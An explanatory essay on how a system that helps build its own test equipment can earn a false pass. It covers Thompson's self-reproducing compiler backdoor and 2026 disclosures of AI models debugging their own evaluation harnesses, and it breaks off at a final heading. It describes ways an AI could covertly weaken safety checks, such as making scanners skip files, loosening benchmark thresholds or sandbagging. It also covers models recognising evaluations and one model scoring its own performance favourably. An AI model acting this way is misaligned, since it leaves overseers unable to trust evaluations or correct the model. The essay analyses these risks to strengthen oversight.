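# Certifying a system with instruments or software that the system itself helped build

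## What goes wrong when a system helps build its own test equipment?

Safety certification means checking a machine, a program or a whole plant against a stated requirement and issuing a verdict. Inspectors can rarely observe safety directly, so they rely on gauge readings, log files or the output of analysis programs, and their verdict is only as good as the equipment that produced this evidence. People usually assume that the thing being tested had no influence on the test equipment, just as a bathroom scale is useful partly because the person standing on it didn't help design it.

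AI systems have weakened that assumption. They write software and help design hardware, and some of their output ends up in the tools that people use to judge AI systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, discloses that staff used the model to debug its own evaluation infrastructure. When the system under test helped build the test equipment and then passes, it may be safe, or its influence on the equipment may have produced the result. A false pass, in which an unsafe system passes, looks the same on the certificate as a true one.

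### From the reactor to the certificate

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the standard vocabulary for the science of measurement, uses the term *measuring chain* for the path of a signal from a sensor to an output element. One of its examples is a mechanical chain made up of a Bourdon tube (a curved tube that straightens as the pressure inside it rises), a system of levers, two gears and a dial. The measuring chain behind a modern safety certificate is longer. It runs from the system's behaviour to the verdict and includes sensors, recording, analysis code, the final report, and often a verifier, which is a program that checks mathematically whether a design meets a requirement.

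Suppose the pressure in a chemical plant's reactor vessel must never exceed 10 bar. An AI controller sets the valves and the cooling water, and the owner wants a certificate that the controller will respect the limit. The same AI has already designed the pressure sensor, written the script that analyses the logs, and written the verifier's front end, which translates the engineers' requirement and the controller's code into the verifier's formal language.

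The pressure, which had been steady at 9.5 bar, jumps to 10.6 bar for a fifth of a second. A diaphragm in the sensor flexes, and a circuit turns the movement into a voltage. To suppress electrical noise, the sensor's built-in software averages the signal over each half-second, and the half-second containing the spike averages 9.94 bar. A recorder stores that number with the time. The analysis script reads a week of these numbers, discards those that look like electrical faults and prints the highest of the rest, 9.94. The front end has translated "the pressure never exceeds 10 bar" as "the averaged reading never exceeds 10 bar", and the verifier has correctly proved the second statement. The report contains a clean log and a valid proof, so the controller passes.

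Every part of that chain worked as designed. Averaging is a reasonable way to deal with noise, and an engineer who compared the sensor with its data sheet would find nothing wrong. But the AI that chose to average over half a second also works the valves in a way that produces spikes of a fifth of a second. To notice the connection, an inspector would need the provenance of each tool, meaning a record of who or what designed, wrote and built it, and with which other tools.

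The verifier is central to guaranteed-safe AI, a proposed family of approaches that would give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee instead of relying on a record of good behaviour in tests. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings (for the plant, the equations of the reactor). A specification states which effects are acceptable (pressure below 10 bar), and a verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification within the world model. In Britain the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backs work of this kind with £59 million. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, the original plan of early 2024 was to show that frontier AI could be useful in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so to build support for deploying powerful AI only behind verifiable "gatekeepers". ARIA has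 since revised its thinking, and its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, now describes fleets of AI agents that model and verify critical systems. In that version, AI builds parts of the chain by design. The proof holds only relative to the world model, so if engineers fitted that model to readings from the plant's half-second sensor, the guarantee would have the same blind spot as the sensor.

### Influence before the test, interference during it

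Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of a machine that defeated its own safety test, though they did it by detecting the test, not by helping to build the test equipment. Their software recognised when the car was on a laboratory test rig and changed the engine's calibration, so that emissions were low in the laboratory and much higher on the road. Regulators call such a component a defeat device. Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, applies the term to AI and gives it three necessary elements: something that detects the test, a concealed switch in behaviour that depends on the detection, and a resulting gap between performance in the test and performance in use. Training can produce a defeat device that nobody installed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that over the preceding year some frontier systems had shown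 that they could recognise evaluations and act differently when they did.

In the Volkswagen case, the laboratory's instruments measured the exhaust correctly, but the emissions they measured were unrepresentative of normal driving. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road, under conditions the software did not treat as a test. Remedies for AI systems follow the same logic. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* suggests removing the cues that let a system recognise an evaluation, and Ferrara proposes varying one kind of cue at a time and looking for jumps in behaviour.

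None of this helps the chemical plant. Its controller need not recognise a test or behave differently during one, and could even be switched off while the script runs. If the inspectors disguised the test perfectly, the pressure signal would still pass through the half-second average. A system's influence on the design remains in the equipment, where it can outlast the system and affect the verdict on a later one. A single system could both influence the equipment and behave differently during tests, but disguising the tests better would address only the second problem.

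### Three routes to a false pass

The simplest failure comes from a mistake that the system and the tool share. Suppose the AI's understanding of the reactor's chemistry omits a side reaction that begins above a certain temperature and releases gas. The controller lets the vessel get too hot because it doesn't account for that reaction. The sensor's range stops at 12 bar because the pressure couldn't get that high without the gas. The script then discards any reading stuck at the top of the range as a sensor fault. The same gap in knowledge has created the hazard and hidden it, without anyone intending either.

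People make this kind of error without any help from AI. *AgentTrust* (2026), which presents a tool for intercepting dangerous actions by AI agents, warns that when the same people develop a safety system and its benchmark, the benchmark tacitly encodes the system's strengths. As precautions, the tool's developers kept rules written for invented test websites out of the product, added a benchmark of 630 scenarios in categories that their first benchmark had deliberately left out, and published the data. They still labeled those scenarios themselves, but they invite outsiders to dispute the labels and write new ones. That invitation is probably worth more than the other measures, because developers can only guard against overlaps they have thought of, and they won't have noticed a mistake that the system and the benchmark share.

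A false pass can also come from adjusting the tools until the system passes. New test equipment is usually faulty, so when the controller fails its first trial, it is reasonable to suspect the test script. Someone finds that a third of the alarms were electrical noise and adds a filter. The controller fails again, and someone finds a sensor that reads slightly high. Each correction may be right, but because people look for equipment errors after a failure and stop looking after a pass, errors that help the system pass remain. If the system under test also proposes the repairs, people check each one less carefully, particularly close to a deadline.

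*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how an organisation could drift into this position. The paper reviews Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. In its account, teams first give a model low-risk work such as unit tests and documentation. When the model does well, they give it more work and supervise it less. Eventually the staff no longer understand the code well enough to recognise when something has gone wrong with it, which can happen even if the model is well-intentioned throughout.

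Deliberate corruption, the remaining route, has the most famous precedent. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed that a compiler could plant a back door in other programs with no trace in any source code. Barrett and colleagues describe how an AI might do something similar inside a company that uses its models to maintain its own safety tools. A model with goals of its own might add a pattern that makes a code scanner skip certain files, or loosen a threshold in the scoring of a safety benchmark. In robotics it might set force limits 5–10% above the validated range, which would pass for normal experimental variation. Months later, the company would judge a more capable successor by the weakened standard. They argue that the model would need little skill at concealment, because reviewers cannot keep up with the volume of AI-written changes and designed their review procedures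 with human saboteurs in mind.

The seriousness of these risks is open to dispute. The reviewers rate deliberate undermining as having low to moderate but rising plausibility, and erosion through over-reliance as highly plausible wherever oversight is weak. They identified these pathways by brainstorming, with little access to DeepMind, so the ratings are informed judgements about what could happen, not evidence that it has. Still, the order seems right, which is awkward for developers, because proof that a model had no hostile goals would rule out deliberate corruption but would not prevent shared mistakes or stop a team from adjusting its tools until they gave the answer it wanted.

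### How much evidence a pass loses

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much any of this matters. For a safety test it reads:

P(safe | pass) = P(pass | safe) × P(safe) / [P(pass | safe) × P(safe) + P(pass | unsafe) × P(unsafe)]

In a hypothetical example, inspectors think before the test that the controller is 90% likely to be safe. A safe controller passes 95% of the time, and an unsafe one passes an independent test 5% of the time through ordinary error. Passing the independent test then raises the probability that the controller is safe to 0.855 / (0.855 + 0.005), or about 99.4%.

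Next, suppose there is a 30% chance that an unsafe controller has somehow corrupted the tool, and that a corrupted tool always gives a pass. The false-pass rate becomes 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05, or 33.5%, and the probability that a controller that passes is safe falls to about 96.2%. If unsafe controllers always corrupt the tool, they all pass and the test is useless.

| Test equipment | False-pass rate | Probability safe after a pass | Probability unsafe after a pass |
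|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the controller | 5% | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| 30% chance that an unsafe controller bent it | 33.5% | 96.2% | 3.8% |
| Always bent by an unsafe controller | 100% | 89.5% | 10.5% |

The last row is slightly below the 90% the inspectors started with, because safe controllers sometimes fail the test and unsafe ones now never do. The fall from 99.4% to 96.2% means that the chance that a certified controller is dangerous has grown more than sixfold, from 0.6% to 3.8%. Even a 5% chance of a bent tool would roughly double the original 0.6%.

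Better equipment from the same source recovers very little of the loss. If the plant removed every ordinary error, so that an unbent tool never passed an unsafe controller, the 30% chance of bending would remain, and the probability of safety after a pass would be 96.6%. Repeating the test on the suspect equipment also helps little. Two passes bring the probability to 96.4%, and a third lowers it slightly, to 96.3%, because a bent tool passes the controller every time. Two passes on independent equipment, with unrelated errors, would bring it to about 99.97%.

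The calculation doesn't depend on bad intent either. Suppose the tool is built in good faith, but the team revises it after each failure, up to five times, and each revision has a 20% chance of turning the failure into a pass whether or not the controller is safe. An unsafe controller then passes about 69% of the time, and a controller that passes is about 92.8% likely to be safe, which is lower than in the case with a 30% chance of bending.

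The weak point here is the 30% estimate of how often an unsafe controller would have biased the tool in its own favor. A plant can estimate ordinary error by running its equipment on cases with known answers. This rate is much harder to estimate, because the evidence for it would be false passes, which look the same as real ones.

In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, the philosophers of science Bovens and Hartmann analyse a more general version of the problem. In their basic model, an instrument is either fully reliable or no better than a randomiser, and its reliability is independent of whether the hypothesis is true. Suppose the hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true, the instrument has a 50% chance of being reliable, a randomiser gives positive reports half the time, and the test is moderately strong. A positive report then raises the probability of the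 hypothesis from 50% to 62.5%. Bovens and Hartmann then drop the assumption of independence and let the instrument be more likely to work if the hypothesis is true. This version fits the plant, where the sensor is more trustworthy if the controller is safe.

They found that a link between the hypothesis and the instrument can help when the hypothesis is improbable, because a positive report then raises confidence in both. When the hypothesis is already probable, independent support for the instrument is better, and the advantage of independence grows with the chance that an unreliable instrument gives a positive report. Certification usually meets both conditions that favour independence, because few owners submit a controller they expect to fail, and a corrupted tool passes almost everything.

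Bovens and Hartmann also found that reassurance about an instrument can make its reports weaker evidence. An investigator who doubts an instrument may consult an expert, whose theory of how it works makes it seem more reliable. If that theory is tied to the hypothesis under test, then for some values of the probabilities a positive report supports the hypothesis less than it would have without the consultation. The plant's engineers would run this risk if they settled their doubts about the pressure sensor by accepting the controller's own explanation of why it works.

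## How did a compiler hide a change that its source code did not show?

An inspector who doubts the plant's analysis script can ask for its source code and read it. That helps only if the program running on the plant's computer does what the source code specifies. Programmers write source code in a language such as C, and a compiler, which is itself a program, translates it into an executable. The computer runs the executable, a file of numeric instructions for the processor that hardly anyone reads.

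Developers usually write a compiler in the language it translates; for example, they write a C compiler in C. Only the first version needs another language. They then compile each new version with the executable of the previous one. This lets them work in a language they know well, and any improvement in the compiler also improves its own executable. But each new executable depends both on source code that anyone can inspect and on a previous executable that almost nobody inspects.

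### A trap door that survives recompilation

In *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis*, US Air Force officers Karger and Schell (1974) reported how they had broken into Multics, a shared operating system that was then among the most secure on the market. They warned that an attacker who changed the operating system's executable could leave a "trap door", a concealed way back in. It would not appear in any source listing, but it would disappear when someone recompiled the system.

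Karger and Schell wrote that an attacker could get round this by putting a trap door in the compiler. The altered compiler would detect when it was compiling the most privileged part of Multics and add a trap door to the result. The compiler was itself written in PL/I, the language it translated, so it could also add the alteration to each new version of itself. They estimated that this would cost perhaps five times as much as their other break-ins, which had come to less than $4,000. They thought a foreign agent would consider even several hundred times as much a nominal sum.

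Karger and Schell didn't build the compiler trap door, but they planted a simpler one in the Multics development system at MIT to see whether the manufacturer, Honeywell, would notice. In *Thirty Years Later* (2002), they recall that Honeywell shipped it to a computer in the Pentagon. They had made it harmless, though changing a single instruction would have armed it. Their 1974 report hinted that it existed, yet nobody found it until about a year later, when it returned an odd error during a security audit at General Motors. The Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to supply source code so that the Pentagon could recompile Multics itself, but a trap door in the compiler would have defeated this precaution.

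### Thompson's three steps

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system at Bell Labs, read about the idea in the Air Force report and made it work. In his lecture, he built up to the attack in three steps, starting with a program that prints its own source code. The program stores the text once, as data, and uses it twice. It first prints the data as a list of numbers, which reproduces the stored copy, and then prints the same data as ordinary text, which reproduces the rest. This avoids the endless repetition that would result if the instruction to print had to contain the whole text, including the instruction itself. Thompson pointed out that another program can easily write such a program, which can carry any amount of extra material.

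Thompson's second step shows how a compiler can retain information that its source code does not contain. C programmers write `\v` for a vertical tab, which is character number 11 in ASCII. Suppose a compiler doesn't yet support `\v`. Its developer can't define `\v` as `\v` in the source code, because the existing compiler would reject it. The developer therefore writes the number 11, compiles, installs the new executable, and only then replaces the 11 with `\v`. The source code now contains a circular definition and no number. Every later compiler still produces 11, because the compiler that built it did. Thompson called this the nearest thing to a "learning" program he had seen.

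A mistake could persist in the same way. If the developer typed 12 by accident and then tidied up the source code, every later compiler would turn a vertical tab into a form feed, and someone checking the source code would find nothing wrong. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, calls any executable that doesn't correspond to its source code "corrupted", and "maliciously corrupted" only if the mismatch is deliberate.

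Thompson's last step combined the other two. He added two rules to the compiler's source code. When compiling the Unix login program, the compiler would insert code that accepted a password known to Thompson as well as the user's real one. When compiling its own source code, it would insert both rules, using the self-printing technique to supply their text. He compiled this version once, installed the executable and restored the original source code. From then on, anyone who compiled the clean source code with the installed compiler got another corrupted compiler.

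### Running the original code

At a conference in March 2023, Thompson said that he still had the code and that nobody had ever asked him for it. Russ Cox, a developer of the Go programming language, then asked him for a copy. *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (Cox, 2023) describes what happened when Cox ran it on an emulated Unix system of the period. The files date from June 1975, a year after the Air Force report. The attack is 99 lines of C and a 20-line script that converts the program's text into the numbers it needs to print itself.

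The attack substitutes text, though Cox had imagined that it would manipulate the compiler's internal representation of a program. The attack's code runs where the compiler reads its input, one line at a time. If a line starts with `namep = crypt(pwbuf);`, where the login program encrypts the password a user has typed, the code adds a few instructions to the end of the line. These let in anyone who gives "codenih" as the password for an existing account. To identify the compiler, the code looks for three characteristic lines in order and adds its own text only after finding all three.

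Cox then compiled the same clean compiler source code twice. The clean compiler produced an executable of 10,724 bytes, and the corrupted one produced 12,918 bytes. He installed the corrupted compiler and used it to rebuild both the compiler and the login program from clean source code. The new compiler was still 12,918 bytes, and he logged in as the system's administrator with the password "codenih".

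A common way to check a compiler also fails here. Developers have the compiler compile its own source code, have the result compile the same source again, and compare the two executables. Wheeler warns that a corrupted compiler can pass this test, and the one in Cox's run did. After one extra round to remove a file name that the compiler had stored in its output, successive generations were byte-for-byte identical. Like the repeated tests on suspect equipment at the plant, the comparison shows only that the tool is consistent.

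Writing the plant's analysis script in an interpreted language, which needs no compiling, would not help either. The script would still need another program, the interpreter, to run it, and Wheeler notes that interpreters ultimately depend on machine code too. An attacker would corrupt the interpreter instead.

### How the victims noticed

Anyone with a clean executable of the same version would have noticed the 2,194 extra bytes, but Thompson's victims, another Bell Labs group working on a version of Unix called PWB, didn't have one. They copied the compiler from his group's machine, and they took the executable along with the source code because the C compiler was changing so quickly that an old version could seldom compile the newest source code. John Mashey, who used the affected system, explained this in a 1982 message that Plotnick reposted in *Need trojan horse info* (1983).

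*Thompson trojan put into practice* (Linderman, 2021) quotes an email in which Thompson describes what happened next. The PWB group noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time they recompiled it. A mistake Thompson had made in the self-printing part added an extra zero to its stored text each time. Cox points out that executables on that system always had an even number of bytes, so the file would have grown by two bytes at every second rebuild. The group experimented until they broke the self-copying, and Thompson isn't sure they ever understood what they had found.

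Linderman also remembers that a colleague ran `nm`, a tool that lists the names of the routines in an executable, and saw a routine that didn't appear in the source code. Mashey agrees that this exposed the attack. He says Thompson was too lazy to avoid making the extra code a separate function, and that the group would never have found the attack otherwise. According to Dennis Ritchie, the creator of C, the corruption lasted several months and ended when someone copied in an executable from another system. *Joy of reproduction* (Ritchie, 1982) doesn't mention the growing file.

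The details vary, but both clues came from carelessness that an attacker could correct. The version that Cox ran doesn't grow, and an attacker who inserted the code directly into an existing routine would have added no new name to the list. It is therefore only mildly reassuring that people found the attack without looking for it.

The hidden change probably went no further than PWB. The *back door* entry in the Jargon File, a glossary of hacker slang, repeats a rumour that the corrupted login program reached the company BBN and that someone used it to log in as "kt". Thompson told Cox that this could not have happened, and Cox adds that the code works only for accounts that already exist.

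### An inspection tool that hides the evidence

Someone who suspects an executable can examine it with a disassembler, which turns numeric instructions back into readable ones. But the disassembler is also a compiled program. A third rule in a corrupted compiler could detect the disassembler's source code and make the compiled disassembler omit the back door from its listings, so the inspector would see no sign of it.

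It is unclear whether Thompson went this far. Schneier on Security's *Countering "Trusting Trust"* (2006) and Wheeler both report that he did, and that nobody detected the attack. However, Thompson doesn't mention a disassembler in his lecture, nor does Ritchie in his message, and the code that Cox ran has no rule for one. That code doesn't settle the question, because Thompson didn't keep the faulty version that PWB used. The claim that nobody noticed anything does conflict with what Thompson and the PWB users say. If `nm` did list the extra routine, at least one inspection tool was still reporting accurately on the compiler.

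The surviving code contains a simpler trick of the same kind. The attack worked in the preprocessor, the stage of the compiler that prepares the text for translation. Users could ask to see the preprocessor's output, which was the obvious place to look for inserted lines. When they did, the added code did nothing, so they saw clean text, while ordinary compilations still received the back door. Volkswagen's software likewise behaved differently during a test than in normal use.

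### What the attack needs

Thompson said he could have chosen any program that handles other programs, and that such bugs become harder to detect at lower levels, such as a processor's microcode. The verifier's front end at the plant also handles other programs, because it translates the controller's code.

An attack like Thompson's depends on three conditions:

- The checking tool descends from the suspect, which built it or built something it relies on.
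- The suspect can recognise the checking tool, so that it corrupts that tool and leaves other work alone.
- The corruption carries forward into later versions without anyone having to put it back.

All three of the plant's AI-built tools meet the condition of descent, though the sensor meets it less completely, because the AI chose how long to average the signal but the diaphragm still bends under the real pressure. Software can meet the condition even if the AI didn't write it. Engineers who write their own analysis script but build it with a compiler that the AI maintains are in much the same position as the PWB group.

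Thompson's design was fragile because the compiler had to recognize the login program. If someone had reworded one line of that program, its next build would have had no backdoor. An AI doesn't have this problem, because engineers who ask it for a tool tell it what the tool is for. They could try to withhold the purpose, for instance by requesting a general-purpose noise filter instead of a filter for the reactor's pressure sensor. But vague requests tend to produce poor tools, and a pressure range in bar or the layout of a log file might still reveal the purpose.

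A verifier offers more protection if it is older than the controller, because nobody can write a rule to detect code that doesn't exist yet. But an AI that knows of a gap in an old verifier could still write a controller to fit that gap, even though the verifier contains no rule about the controller.

Unlike a compiler, most of these tools don't pass their flaws on to the next version themselves. A pressure sensor doesn't manufacture its successor, and an analysis script doesn't write the next script. Their flaws last because engineers reuse design files or copy old code, which anyone can examine. A verifier is more like a compiler if its developers use it to check its own next version. If it wrongly accepts a certain kind of error, it could approve a successor with the same fault, although that fault would normally be visible in the source code. The more serious risk comes from the AI, because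 if the same model writes each new version of the tool, it can put back a flaw that someone has removed.

### Where the comparison with a compiler fails

An AI that did this would not need self-copying code. It could write a new flaw every time, perhaps an averaging period in one sensor and a rule for discarding readings in the next script. There would be no fixed text to search for and no file that grew with each rebuild, so the clues that helped the PWB group would be missing. Comparison would also be harder. Diverse double-compiling rebuilds a compiler using an unrelated one and compares the results. This depends on compilers giving the same output for the same input, which they generally do, but an AI asked twice for the same script may well write two different scripts that are both correct.

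An inspector can find the flaw in an AI-built tool by reading its source code, whereas Thompson's source code contained no trace of his change. Unless the AI has also corrupted a compiler, a script that discards dangerous readings must contain an instruction to discard them. But that instruction may look sensible. A reviewer who found an unexplained password in a login program would know at once that something was wrong, but would not be alarmed by the pressure sensor's half-second average.

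The AI model is harder to inspect than anything it writes. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set by training, and no readable source code states what the model will do. It resembles Thompson's executable, which produced the number 11 although 11 appeared nowhere in the source code. A tendency to write lenient tests could likewise be in the weights, and could remain there even if reviewers caught the flaws it caused in one script after another.

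### Attacks on real build tools

In 2015 attackers circulated altered copies of Xcode, Apple's software for building iPhone apps. These copies added malicious code to apps whose source code was clean, without the developers' knowledge. The attack, known as XcodeGhost, affected about 4,000 apps. The altered Xcode didn't infect other development tools, so the corruption did not pass from one tool to the next as Thompson's did.

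The Induc-A virus, which the security company Sophos discovered in August 2009, came closer. On each machine it reached, it looked for Delphi, a programming system for Windows, and altered part of its standard library. Every program a developer then compiled on that machine carried the virus and could pass it to the next developer who ran the program. The virus had probably been spreading for at least a year. When antivirus software flagged their products, some vendors insisted the alarms were false, since nobody had tampered with the finished programs.

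Cox observes that attackers hardly need Thompson's method today, because almost nobody checks whether a published executable matches its source code. XcodeGhost, for example, got into thousands of apps without copying itself into any compiler. Similarly, self-copying would let a corrupted tool mislead safety inspectors for years, but a system can be wrongly certified if just one tool is corrupted on the day of the test.

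## Which AI systems already help build the tools that evaluate them?

The plant's controller is hypothetical, but in February 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a model that had worked on the tests used to evaluate it.

Both models can act as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. Before releasing such a model, a developer evaluates it. A program called a harness gives the model each task and records what it does, and a grader scores the record. The developer then publishes the results in a system card. Some evaluations measure whether the model behaves well, while others measure whether it is capable enough to be dangerous, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. In evaluations of dangerous capabilities, a false pass means that the score understated the model's ability.

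### Two announcements in February 2026

Anthropic staff used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively, through the coding tool Claude Code, to debug the infrastructure used to evaluate it, analyse the results and fix problems, according to the section of the model's system card on "evaluation integrity under time pressure". The company acknowledges that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, could influence the infrastructure that measures it. It also warns that teams on tight schedules may accept code changes they don't fully understand. Anthropic said it was monitoring the risk and developing mitigations, but did not name any.

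Debugging probably does less harm to capability tests than to tests of behaviour. Developers, like the plant's engineers, tend to look for bugs after a disappointing result. Fixing a bug found this way makes the model look safer in a test of behaviour, but in a capability test it raises the score and so makes the model look more dangerous.

OpenAI, in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), called GPT-5.3-Codex its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". The team used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results and evaluations. The model also built applications that let researchers see how its behaviour differed from that of earlier models. (The announcement mentions work on a "harness" too, but that was apparently the software that runs the model for customers.)

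In one of OpenAI's examples, GPT-5.3-Codex chose measures of its own performance, applied them and reported a favourable result. A researcher wanted to know how much more work the model was getting done per turn. The model devised several simple text-matching rules to count clarifying questions, satisfied and dissatisfied replies from users, and signs of progress. It ran them over all the session logs and wrote a report, concluding that users were happier and that it made more progress per turn. Little depended on the answer, because the subject was productivity.

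Ars Technica cautioned in *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) that headlines saying "Codex built itself" were an overstatement. OpenAI had described using the model to manage deployments, debug and handle test results, tasks that some other software companies also give to AI. The correction is fair, but a model that handles test results could bias an evaluation without having built itself.

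### The dispute over Anthropic's reassurance

Anthropic thought Opus 4.6 had not posed a significant risk to its own evaluations. It reasoned that models trained by its current methods were unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.

The second reason is partly circular. Much of the evidence about the model's goals came from evaluations, and the model had helped debug the infrastructure for them. If it had corrupted the tests, Anthropic would still have found nothing. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of the system card, raises the same problem about the model's growing skill at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed. He agrees that this skill probably wasn't invalidating the tests yet, but asks whether anyone would know if it were. A developer would see models get better at deception without ever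 catching one deceiving it, and eventually this would be because the deception was working.

The evaluation wasn't entirely circular, because Anthropic also had reports from staff who had used the model, customers in a pilot, and external testers. But the external testing was limited. Mowshowitz notes in the second part of his review that the UK's AI Security Institute had an early version for three working days. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could not reach a formal assessment in the time it had because the model so often remarked that it was being evaluated.

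Anthropic's first reason rests largely on experience with earlier models and not on any test of Opus 4.6, so its strength depends on how well evidence about older models applies to a newer one. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 separately claims that the model was unable to undermine its alignment assessment, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks. This argument is better because it would hold even if the model had bad intentions. But estimates of what a model can do also come from tests. One test measured whether the model could choose strategically how often to take a harmful action. Anthropic doubted the result because it had so little success in getting the model to show its full ability, and it had no alternative test. METR (2026), an outside evaluator, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting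 claims weak.

All of these arguments are about deliberate corruption, so they don't rule out a mistake shared by the model and its harness. For a model of this kind in early 2026, a shared mistake was probably the more likely cause of a false pass.

Mowshowitz complains more broadly that most of the system card consists of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. He quotes two other critics, neither of whom treats the disclosure as evidence of imminent disaster. Peter Wildeford credits Anthropic with publishing more than most companies would, but wants independent evaluators with real authority. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh doesn't expect Opus 4.6 to be dangerous, but objects to Anthropic "marking their own homework" as models approach more consequential thresholds. He adds that critics can't simply punish the most transparent company. Doing so would give the next company a reason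 to leave such a section out.

### How much of the code AI writes

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic was adding to its production systems, up from low single digits in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gave the higher figure in its title, citing the same research. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report described Claude's share only as a "large majority", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

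The figure for production code doesn't show how much of the evaluation code Claude wrote. A small share would be surprising, given what Anthropic had already disclosed about Opus 4.6. Line counts also overstate a model's influence when engineers specify exactly what they want, and understate it when a few lines determine how a test is scored.

The volume of code may matter more than the share. The Next Web also reports that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2024. An engineer who spent as many hours on review as in 2024 would have an eighth of the time for each line.

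AI now does much of the reviewing too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the August document, says that Claude Opus 4.8 now checks proposed code changes for the usual concerns, and infers that people no longer do most of the company's internal code reviews. If so, one Claude model could write a change to a harness, another could review it, and the change could go into use without a person reading it. It matters more whether Anthropic applies a stricter rule to evaluation code, which the overall percentages don't show.

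### What Anthropic disclosed about later models

Anthropic's next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, was more capable and worked with less supervision. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) reports that staff used it widely for research, model training, security and deployment safeguards, sometimes with little human interaction. The report's list of dangers includes a model altering the results of AI safety research. Anthropic could not rule out any danger on the list based on limits to the model's access, because the model had the opportunity to cause most of them. The company also admits to errors in its evaluation processes. It didn't think they posed a significant risk with this model, but says the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones.

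Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review for Mythos Preview. It held the review before giving staff general access to an early version, to reduce the chance that the model would damage internal infrastructure. At least one test therefore came before the model's widespread use inside the company. But a day is short, and internal use began on 24 February, six weeks before the system card appeared, so the model could have been working on the company's software while the remaining evaluations were still under way.

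The August 2026 Risk Report lists further measures that Anthropic plans to complete before AI can substantially automate its research. According to Mowshowitz, one is to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Such logs could supply much of the provenance that the plant's inspector was missing, but the search would be another AI-operated instrument that someone would have to test.

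In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Axios reports in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic gave the same reason in its later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

### From writing tests to reviewing the report

AI now plays some part in every stage of evaluation at Anthropic, from producing test material to reviewing the final report. The model doing the work is sometimes the system under test and sometimes a related model.

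| Link in the chain | Documented use | Model that did the work | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test generation | Writing data that looks harmless but makes a model misaligned, for safety research | Claude agents | Mowshowitz |
| Harness code | Debugging the evaluation infrastructure | Opus 4.6, the system under test | Anthropic |
| Grading | Scoring transcripts for deliberate underperformance | Sonnet 4.5, an older relative | Mowshowitz |
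| Result analysis | Diagnosing test results | Early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex, the system under test | OpenAI |
| Interpretability | Helping researchers interpret Opus 4.6's internal activity | Activation oracles | Anthropic |
| Final report | Reviewing the August 2026 Risk Report | Claude | Mowshowitz |

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal activity, which may reveal problems even when the model's written answers are reassuring. Researchers who use an activation oracle still rely on a model's description, though, because the oracle is itself a language model, trained to answer questions about patterns in this internal activity. The other methods that Anthropic used on Opus 4.6 depend less on a second model's descriptions.

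An AI grader can limit what human reviewers see, as it did in the grading of Opus 4.6. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model had sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, on tests of dangerous capabilities. According to Mowshowitz, the company drew 1,000 transcripts at random from the final model, two partly trained versions and a version without safeguards, and had Sonnet 4.5 score each one. A researcher then reviewed Sonnet 4.5's responses where it had given any score for sandbagging or at least 3 out of 10 for concerning behaviour, and found no explicit sandbagging by Opus 4.6.

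If a grader catches a fraction *s* of all cases and finds none in *n* transcripts, the true rate is below about 3/(*n* × *s*), with 95% confidence. For 1,000 transcripts, the limit is 0.3% with a perfect grader and 3% with one that catches only one case in ten. The final model accounted for only part of the sample. If its share was a quarter, the limits for that model rise to 1.2% and 12%.

Everything therefore depends on *s*, and estimating it would require people to read some of the transcripts that the grader passed as well as those it flagged. Anthropic acknowledged that subtle sandbagging the model never put into words could easily go undetected.

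Anthropic tested whether Claude favours Claude models when it grades transcripts. Researchers labelled transcripts as Claude's or another model's and compared the scores. After they controlled for the contents, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 showed only a small bias towards Claude. Mowshowitz objects that a model might recognise Claude's writing without a label, in which case changing the label would not remove the bias. Even an impartial grader could miss the same errors as the model it was grading.

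Claude's review of the Risk Report is some evidence that the model does not always defend its developer. Anthropic published the review inside the report, and Mowshowitz notes that Claude challenged one of the company's arguments for low risk, about whether Anthropic's measurements had become targets during development. This is only one example, though, and a reviewer can be candid about an argument and still miss an error in the data behind it.

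### Tests of whether models undermine safety research

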